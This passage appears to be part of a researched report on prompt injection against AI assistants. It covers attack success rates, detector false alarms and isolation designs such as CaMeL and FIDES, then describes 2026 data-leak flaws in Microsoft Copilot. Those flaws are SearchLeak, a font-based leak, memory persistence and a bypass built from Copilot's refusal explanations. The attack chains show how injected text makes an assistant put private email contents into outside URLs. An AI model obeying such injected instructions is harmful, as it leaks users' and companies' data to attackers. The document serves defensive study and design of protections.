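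Nasr and colleagues also bypassed combinations of detectors, whereas nobody in the follow-up phase of LLMail-Inject got past the full set protecting GPT-4o-mini. The automated attackers had better feedback and more computing power, which may explain the difference. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

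### Training against an automated attacker

Training on a fixed collection of attacks had failed before, in research on image recognition. Nasr and colleagues note that generating new attacks during training worked there, but protected models mainly against the kinds of attack generated. OpenAI has since tried something similar with language models, building an automated attacker called GPT-Red that sends a prompt, observes the response and revises the prompt until it achieves a harmful goal. Training against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 much more robust, according to OpenAI, quoted in The Hacker News (2026).

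OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The tests used different models and scenarios, but finding a working attack may no longer take hundreds of people.

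TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that by August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. GPT-Red had helped to train the model, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would handle attackers who work differently. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, 3.77% of attacks succeeded. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol in October. TechRepublic cautions that these percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

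### How current models compare

OpenAI's percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because Gray Swan counts a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks succeeds. Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of models on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

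iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for Google's Gemini 4 models and places Anthropic's close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that companies can run on their own computers. The table below sets these beside PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test based on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The figure for Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan column comes from the July test.

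| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks, Gray Swan | Attack success on office tasks, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

The choice of model therefore matters a lot, and a company that runs an open model itself may be taking on much more risk. The worst result in Gray Swan's test was 94.3%, for an open model from Nvidia. But the rate for one model can also vary greatly between tests. Opus 5 did five times worse on PromptArmor's tasks than on Gray Swan's. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on PromptArmor's tasks was 33.3%, almost nine times its rate in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection.

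PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its attacks also came from a different source, real attack chains that its researchers had found and adapted to office work. Its newer results show progress, with 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Both figures have margins of error of about four percentage points, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain.

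According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Ye and colleagues described this kind of failure as role confusion, and Kolter's warning suggests that better training has not eliminated it.

The best result was for Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's additional safeguards on, and 3.7% of the time with them off. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate with the safeguards on could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. One safeguard scans incoming text, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Because the second works even if the model has already followed an injection, the result does not show that detection and training are enough by themselves.

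### What a low success rate means for a persistent attacker

Against a defence that misses 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, which would imply a success rate of 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For a later Anthropic model in February 2026, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% rate would make success almost certain by the 200th.

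Some situations are much easier to attack than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* in a given situation, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this probability over all situations can never exceed the value obtained by putting the average *p* into the same formula. In an extreme case, if attacks always succeed in 1% of situations and never in the rest, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 200.

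Assuming that attempts are independent can also make a defence look better than it is, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. An attacker who finds an email that works on one employee's assistant can also send it to thousands of other people who use the same product. If the attacker practised on a private account, the victims' companies will never see the failed attempts.

A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in tests of coding agents, with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is very secure. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

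### The cost of false alarms

A classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more emails, but some of those emails will be harmless. If a company receives 50,000 harmless external emails a day and its classifier flags 0.5% of them, it wrongly blocks 250 a day. Suppose ten attacks also arrive and the classifier catches all of them. Only ten of the 260 blocked emails, or about 4%, are attacks, and someone has to find them among the rest, which may include emails the company needs, such as a supplier's revised price.

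Abdelnabi and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 emails from Enron, a former energy company whose staff emails are public. These emails are longer than those in the contest and contain many ordinary requests to send or forward something. The language model judge wrongly flagged 5.0% of them, which would be 2,500 a day at the example company. The full set of detectors flagged 10.0%, or 5,000 a day. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that rate too high for real use without further adjustment.

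Microsoft's classifier flagged none of the 1,000, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 150 emails a day. It missed about 40% of the attacks in the replay, while the judge missed fewer than 1%. No detector in this comparison had both few false alarms and few missed attacks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues think detectors should rely less on an email's wording and more on its context. Such a detector would check whether an instruction is addressed to the employee or the assistant, whether the proposed action fits the current task, and whether the employee asked for it. It would have to make its final check just before the assistant acts.

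## Designs that keep untrusted content away from privileged tools, 2023 to 2025

Filters and training are meant to stop a model from following instructions in untrusted content. Since 2023, some researchers have instead assumed that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and have tried to limit what the model can then do. Microsoft already did this for one action when it let Copilot draft emails but left sending them to the employee. The designs described here extend the idea to the whole assistant. They aim for isolation, which means that untrusted content cannot determine which privileged tools run or where protected data goes.

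In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted input, once an agent has read it, to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, noting that computer vision researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make models resist images altered to fool them and have not solved the problem. They therefore look for more limited agents that are still useful.

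### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the employee's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. If the purchasing manager asks for a summary of her latest email, the design works like this:

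1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, again giving the privileged model only the name.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the manager's screen.

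If the email contains instructions to search the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow them but has no search tool, and the privileged model, which has one, never receives them. The controller thus provides some of the separation that parameterised queries give a database.

The design depends on keeping the quarantined model's output away from the privileged model, because a summary can carry an injection. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". The controller can then check that the output is on the list and pass it on.

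The proposal also covered the ways data could leave the assistant. An assistant that mixes untrusted content with private data should not produce links or images that point to outside addresses, and should call only services that can be trusted not to leak data. The proposal dates from April 2023, the same month Samoilenko and Rehberger reported the image leak.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also trick the user into leaking data, for example with an injected summary that includes a block of encoded data and a promise of a funny picture to anyone who pastes it into a certain website. Willison doubted that asking users to approve each action would help much, because they would learn to click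 "OK" as fast as possible.

### A planned step with the wrong address

The two-model design has another gap, which Willison did not notice at the time. Google DeepMind researchers described it two years later in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, an employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

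The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But only the quarantined model may read the notes, so it has to extract the address. If an attacker has put instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there using only tools that the employee's request required.

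Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe the gap as the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions, and data flow is the movement of values into those calls. The two-model design protects control flow, but an attacker can still change a value such as an address or an account number. In the example from Siu and colleagues, the same weakness let the recipe page determine the choice of payment card.

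### CaMeL: the request becomes a program

The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address. The privileged model writes all of this before the assistant reads any email.
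2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each step. When it fetches the email, it tags the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address, which must have the format of an email address. The interpreter records that this value came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags. The policy in this example allows only trusted recipients. If the company's policies list Bob's address as known, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the assistant can ask the employee to approve it.

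An attacker who altered the address would therefore be stopped at the last step, unless the employee approved the message. Unlike ordinary access control, a policy can also check the recipient against a document's permitted readers, which would keep a confidential contract from going to an outsider.

CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, but the tags only carry information about a value, which a policy uses to decide whether to allow a tool call. They do not grant permission themselves, as Hardy's capabilities do.

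The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own computers. The provider of the larger, privileged model would then see the employee's requests but not the emails.

Planning everything in advance is also CaMeL's main restriction. The privileged model has to write the program that processes each tool's output without having seen an example of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that CaMeL's developers therefore had to add the output format to every tool description, a modest job that a company needs to do only once for each set of tools.

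A task is much harder to plan when its steps are in the untrusted text. A program can include branches and loops for foreseeable situations, such as an email with no address in it. But if the manager says "do what the supplier asks in this email", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of separating planning from untrusted data.

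CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must also specify and maintain the policies, and that frequent approval requests may tire people into agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, has trouble thinking through such policies himself and is nervous about leaving them to users. Nevertheless, he considered CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

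### AgentDojo and CaMeL's results

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and attackers' goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. The researchers paired every task with every goal in the same workplace:

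(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases.

AgentDojo measures how many of its 97 ordinary tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, how many attack cases end with the user's task completed, and how many end with the attacker's goal achieved. It checks the final state of the simulated workplace with ordinary code, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

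With GPT-4o and no added defence, an attack that named the right user and model succeeded in 47.7% of cases. The tool filter, a simple form of isolation, reduced attack success to 7.5%. With this filter, the model chooses the tools it will need before reading any untrusted data, and the agent can use only those. If the user asked only for a summary, instructions injected into an email can't make the agent send anything.

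The filter does not help when the attacker needs only the tools the task requires, which was true in 17% of cases. An assistant that has to send Bob a document needs the tool for sending email, and the filter does not check the address. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that an injection could tell the agent to wait for a later request that needs the right tool. Their tests did not cover this because each involved a single task.

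CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, reports these figures and adds that no injection succeeded among the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminated "nearly all" of the attacks. Both statements could be right, because CaMeL does not try to stop injections that only change the wording of an answer.

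The attacks in AgentDojo were not written to defeat CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues examined also looked strong against fixed attacks, until attackers adapted to them. CaMeL is harder to defeat by rewording an attack, however. New wording can get an email past a classifier, but it does not by itself get past CaMeL's policies, which check a value's source and readers. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the program and policies allow, or a value with the wrong tags. Results from AgentDojo's fixed attacks are therefore better evidence for CaMeL than for a detector, but they are weak evidence of how well a company would write its own policies.

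### FIDES: labels for trust and readers

Microsoft researchers published a related design, called FIDES, in May 2025, while the company was still fixing EchoLeak (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, means labelling data by source and permitted readers, and checking the labels before each action.

A FIDES label has two parts, (*i*, *S*). The first part, *i*, is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The second, *S*, is the set of people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two items, it combines their labels as well:

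(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂),

where *i* is T only if *i*₁ and *i*₂ are both T. The result is untrusted if either item is, because whoever wrote that item may have influenced it. Only people who may read both items may read the result, because it could reveal either one. If Ben, Carla and Dev may read one report, and Carla, Dev and Eva may read another, only Carla and Dev may read a summary of the two.

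It is difficult to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything the model had in its context. It then applies two rules before a tool call:

- **The trust rule** allows a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if both the decision to make the call and the values in it are trusted.
- **The reader rule** allows a tool to send data only if everyone who can see the destination may read the data. If *R* is the set of people who can see the destination, the rule requires *R* ⊆ *S*.

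Under the reader rule, injections can still occur, but they can send data only to people already allowed to read it. The trust rule alone would let a trusted instruction send private data to an outsider, on the assumption that the user intended it. Applying both rules gives the strongest protection. A company can also relax the trust rule for particular values, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted message text.

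These rules would make a simple assistant almost unusable, because reading one outside email would make its whole context untrusted, and the trust rule would then block every consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this with hidden variables, which work like the named items in Willison's design. When a tool returns data less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores the data under a name and gives the planning model only the name. It still passes trusted data to the model in full.

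The planning model can pass a hidden variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it, with the result stored in a new hidden variable. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model can arrange this without reading the emails. An injection in the emails can distort the summary but can't change who receives it, because the employee named the colleague.

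The planning model can also open a variable, which makes the model's context untrusted. Some tasks seem to require this. An employee might ask the assistant to check her recent emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. Whether to use the calendar tool then depends on what an outsider wrote.

FIDES can limit the risk by having the quarantined model answer only yes or no. An answer chosen from *m* options carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The company can then let such answers influence a tool call, though an outsider could still cause a false meeting to appear in the calendar. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

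CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in when they plan. CaMeL writes the whole program first, while FIDES chooses one step at a time and can take account of any trusted results so far. This makes FIDES more flexible when a search returns something unexpected, but its model has to decide at each step whether to open a variable.

Neither system tracks everything an outsider might infer. Someone who can see which tools run, and in what order, may learn a little about the private data that led to those choices. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from FIDES's guarantee because blocking them would also block most useful work.

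### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent, which puts everything it reads into its context, and with an agent that uses hidden variables but cannot look inside them. The last column of the table shows the simple average of the four workplaces' completion rates.

| Agent | Rules enforced | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
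|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 61% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 42% |
| Hidden variables only | Yes | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50% |

The tool filter allowed 20 injections in the same test, about as many as FIDES without its rules. Hidden variables reduce the number of successful attacks, but a model that can open them sometimes does, and then follows the instructions inside. FIDES's rules stopped the remaining attacks.

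Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules, a comparison that is useful for choosing between protected designs. A company deciding whether to protect its assistant would care more that FIDES completed 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. On the travel agency tasks, FIDES also did worse than the basic agent under the rules, completing only 41% compared with 73%, because many travel tools were safe to use in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

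Better models can recover some of the lost tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the rules on. With the rules off, it came within 6.3 points of the basic agent across all tasks, compared with 24 points for GPT-4o. But better models cannot recover tasks that the rules are meant to refuse. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, most of them banking or Slack tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the trust rule cannot distinguish a payment made this way from an attack.

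The zeros in the table also depend on how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave FIDES correct labels for every place where an attack could appear. A company has no list of those places, and Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

Costa and colleagues also excluded from the zeros some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. These were attacks that only changed text, and attacks that used actions their rules allowed, such as sending certain Slack messages without a web address. The results therefore show that the software enforced its rules, but not that the rules prevent all harm.

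Both systems have done worse in later tests. An adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in *SecureClaw* (2026), and an agent under FIDES's rules completed 33.2% of tasks in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Even these figures may be too favourable for everyday office work. Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) that benchmarks such as AgentDojo favour isolation because they contain few tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads.

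### Six patterns and what each forbids

A company that needs an assistant for only a few jobs can use something simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, several of which can be combined in one assistant:

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see what its tools return, and may choose only from a fixed list of actions | Make the model choose the wrong action, if the attacker's text is in the request itself |
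| Plan, then execute | Tool results may not add to or change the planned tool calls | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one outside document may not use harmful tools, and may pass on only a restricted result | Make the model misjudge that document |
| Dual model | The model with tools may not read untrusted content | Change a value that a tool later uses |
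| Code, then execute | Untrusted content may not change the program written for the request | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's request may not stay in the context once the assistant has acted on it | Influence the first action |

The map-reduce pattern gives strong protection when a job consists of many small judgements. For example, an assistant may have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly included in the email, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice.

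Planning first protects less. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan fixes both the tools and the recipient. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message her boss receives.

Context minimisation is the only pattern aimed mainly at injections in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include instructions to offer a huge discount. The assistant turns the request into a database search and then deletes the request, so the model that writes the reply receives only the offers.

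For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest planning first, the dual model, or generated code, which CaMeL uses. All three leave the attacker some influence over values. None of them by itself determines where a model may put its answer after reading both an outsider's email and a confidential file, which is what the FIDES labels are designed to do.

### One email and one salary file

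Suppose an employee named Ana asks her assistant to compare the pay figures in an email from outside the company with those in the salary file. To make the comparison, one model has to read both. Only Ana may read the email, while Ana and the human resources department (HR) may read the salary file:

- the email has the label (U, {Ana}).
- the salary file has the label (T, {Ana, HR}).
- the comparison has the label (U, {Ana}).

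The comparison is untrusted because the email is untrusted, and only Ana may read both sources. In their tests, Costa and colleagues counted an email's sender as one of its readers. That would not change the result here, because the outside sender may not read the salary file.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the comparison to Ana | Allowed | Ana is the only person who sees it |
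| Load an image whose address contains the comparison | Refused by the reader rule | Whoever runs the image server could read the address |
| Send an email because the outsider's text triggered it | Refused by the trust rule | An untrusted context produced the call |

The two refusals are independent. The trust rule would block the triggered email even if it were addressed to Ana and revealed nothing. The reader rule would block the image even if Ana had asked for it, because her request doesn't give the server's owner the right to see salaries.

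The same rules would stop the assistant from sending the comparison to HR at Ana's request. HR may read all the salaries, but the label records that HR may not read the email. Ana would have to share the email with HR first, or the company would have to allow an exception. Some refusals like this are unavoidable if the software can't tell which source each part of the comparison came from.

Showing Ana the comparison is also risky. Whoever wrote the email may have made the model misstate the salaries, and the rules allow her to see the false figures. The same rules would have let Copilot show an employee the false bank details in Zenity Labs' demonstration.

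### Which step of EchoLeak each rule would stop

In EchoLeak, an outside email entered Copilot's prompt, the model put company data from the same prompt into an image URL, and the employee's browser loaded the image through Teams. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, not on Copilot, so the analysis below is inferred from FIDES's rules.

None of the rules would have kept the email out of the search results, but none would have had to recognise its disguised instructions, which Microsoft's classifier failed to do.

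Separating the two models would have kept the email from instructing the model that plans and searches. That alone might not have stopped the leak, because Aim's email only had to influence Copilot's answer, without making it run a search or call a tool. If the employee's question required both the email and an internal document, the quarantined model would have read them together and could have written the same image address. Willison's ban on images from outside addresses was meant to stop the next step, loading the image, but it would also have had to cover the Teams service, which was on Microsoft's list of permitted sites.

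The trust rule would have stopped the leak only if Microsoft had treated loading an image as a consequential tool call. It is better suited to attacks like Costello's on ServiceNow, which made an agent change a record.

The reader rule addresses EchoLeak most directly. It would have blocked the image request because the URL contained company data and the attacker could read it. The rule would have worked whichever notation the model used for the image, as long as the check ran when the browser was about to load it.

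FIDES would not have made this check by default. It checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues explain that a developer can check replies too. The software would then have to treat each image in the reply as a separate message to the server that supplies it. Checking the reply only as a message to the employee would not be enough, because the employee may read everything in it.

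The company would also have to know who can read what it sends to that server. If someone had labelled the Teams service as readable only by the employee, the reader rule would have allowed the request.

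## Copilot after the fix: new exit routes in 2026

In July 2025, a month after Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, Microsoft wrote that its engineers respond to such reports by fixing the reported flaw and that they also "look more broadly to protect against the general class of issues, including variants". Researchers published six more ways to get company data out of Microsoft's workplace assistants during 2026, so that claim can now be checked.

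The result depends on which flaws count as the same class. EchoLeak got past a filter that missed some ways of writing an image, then past a content security policy through a Teams service that forwarded requests to outside servers. A narrow repair would add the missing notations to the filter, a broader one would deal with every permitted Microsoft service that forwards requests, and the broadest would close every route by which an injected email can send data out.

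### Leaks through a preview and an inbox

Rehberger reported the earliest of the six leaks to Microsoft on 16 October 2025. Copilot had recently begun to preview web pages it wrote for the user. The preview left out ordinary images, which blocked the usual way of leaking data through them, but a web page can also load background pictures and fonts from other sites. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger asked Copilot for as many ways as possible to load outside material, and one of its suggestions got past the filter.

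A content security policy has separate lists of allowed sources for images and fonts. Copilot's font list was looser and let the browser contact Rehberger's own server. In one test, an employee opened a Word document that an attacker had shared and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Copilot followed the instructions in the document, searched for a particular email and put its contents into the URL of a font. The injected instructions also made Copilot open the preview, which normally stayed closed until the user opened it.

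The policy also varied with the program or site running Copilot. Some lists included Microsoft's test systems, and a few entries contained what looked like employees' user names. Embrace The Red concluded that the policy is not a reliable security boundary in Copilot. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw, CVE-2026-24299, on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report.

Rehberger also found that text in a document could make the leak permanent by getting Copilot to save an instruction in its long-term memory. Copilot would then leak any password the user pasted into a later conversation. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. Its documentation still stated in April 2026 that changes to memory leave no entries in the audit log, so a company could not have used it to look for past attacks.

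*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described another leak in May. Copilot Cowork, one of Microsoft's agents, could send email to the employee's own inbox without approval. Although the email went only to someone already allowed to read the data, it could contain an image from an outside site, which loaded when the employee opened the message. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without signing in. An attacker who received such a link through the image request could download the file.

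### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

The security company Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-42824, was in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employees use to find company emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click could send the subject line of an email to an attacker:

1. The attacker sent the employee a link to Microsoft's real search page. The link also contained text for the search box, and Copilot carried out this text as a request as soon as the page opened. The request was to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image.
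2. The page displayed Copilot's answer while the model was still writing it. Microsoft had a sanitiser, a step that turns web-page code in an answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image.
3. The content security policy did not permit images from the attacker's server, but it did permit Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture for analysis. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the subject line.

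A stolen subject line can be enough to do damage, because many services put one-time security codes there. The attacker could also ask for other things Copilot could find for the employee, such as meeting notes or salary files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a filter that checks website reputation was unlikely to block it.

Varonis argues that the attack needed all three faults. Without the text in the link, the attacker could not have given Copilot any instructions. If the sanitiser had run earlier, the browser would have displayed the image code as text. If Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the policy would have blocked the request.

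That is true of this chain, but an attacker could replace each part with something else. In EchoLeak, an email supplied the instructions and Teams did the forwarding. Repairing one fault would therefore stop SearchLeak but leave the other two available for another attack. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers don't need to do anything. It doesn't specify which of the three faults the company repaired.

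### When a link writes the request

SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection. Copilot received the text as if the employee had typed it, but an outsider had written it. Defences that mark or scan retrieved documents would not have examined this text, because it did not come from a document.

Text supplied by a link would also undermine the isolation designs, which assume that the request comes from the employee. CaMeL's privileged model would have written a program to carry out the link's instructions, and FIDES would have labelled them trusted. FIDES's reader rule could still have blocked the image request, since the attacker was not allowed to read the email. A simpler precaution would be to put the link's text in the search box and wait for the employee to submit it.

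Varonis had already used the same entry point against the consumer version of Copilot, a separate product. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a flaw, Reprompt, in which the safeguards against leaks applied only to the initial request. After one click, the attacker's server could keep sending Copilot new instructions, even after the user closed the chat. Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

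CoSnitch, a later consumer flaw, also began with a link that ran its own prompt. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Varonis found the flaw by asking Copilot why it refused certain requests and using its explanations to bypass its safeguards. Microsoft learned of the flaw in December 2025 and fixed it in August 2026. It too appears to have been limited to the consumer product, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*.

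The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft had known about Reprompt since August 2025. Varonis was surprised that the technique also worked in the enterprise product, where it expected stronger safeguards. Microsoft might have been expected to check this closely related product for variants of the flaw, but Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak, so Microsoft may have had little time to do so.

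Businesses already use prompt-supplying links for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts were meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This practice shows that people click such links and that attackers would not have to invent the method, although it is far less harmful than stealing mail.

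### A critical flaw with a medium score

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own severity scale and 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the critical rating to Varonis, but Microsoft used it too.

The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 7.5. It agreed with Microsoft on every question except whether the victim had to do something. That answer changes the exploitability part of the score, the second number in each sum, and the formula rounds the total up:

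- If the victim must act, as Microsoft judged: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which becomes 6.5.
- If the victim need not act, as the US database judged: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which becomes 7.5.

Microsoft's answer fits the attack better, since nothing happens until the employee opens the link. The US database entered its rating on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack, and the short public description of the flaw does not mention a click. The change history in CVEFeed's copy of *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) includes the database's rating, with no action required from the victim, although The Next Web disputes that the database ever gave a score of 7.5.

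Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5. Only part of this gap comes from the click that SearchLeak required. If EchoLeak had also needed a click, with all else unchanged, it would have scored 8.2. The remaining 1.7 points come from Microsoft's judgement that EchoLeak could alter data and affect resources under a different security authority. It judged that SearchLeak could do neither.

The score also does not reflect how much data the attacker could reach. SearchLeak made Copilot run a search the attacker chose, so anything the employee could find was at risk, whereas in EchoLeak only what Copilot had already loaded was at risk.

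### ReLeak: three ways out for the same email

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called ReLeak. The team, formerly at Aim Security, now belongs to Cato Networks, which bought the company in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Automated testing should make it easier to try many possible exit routes.

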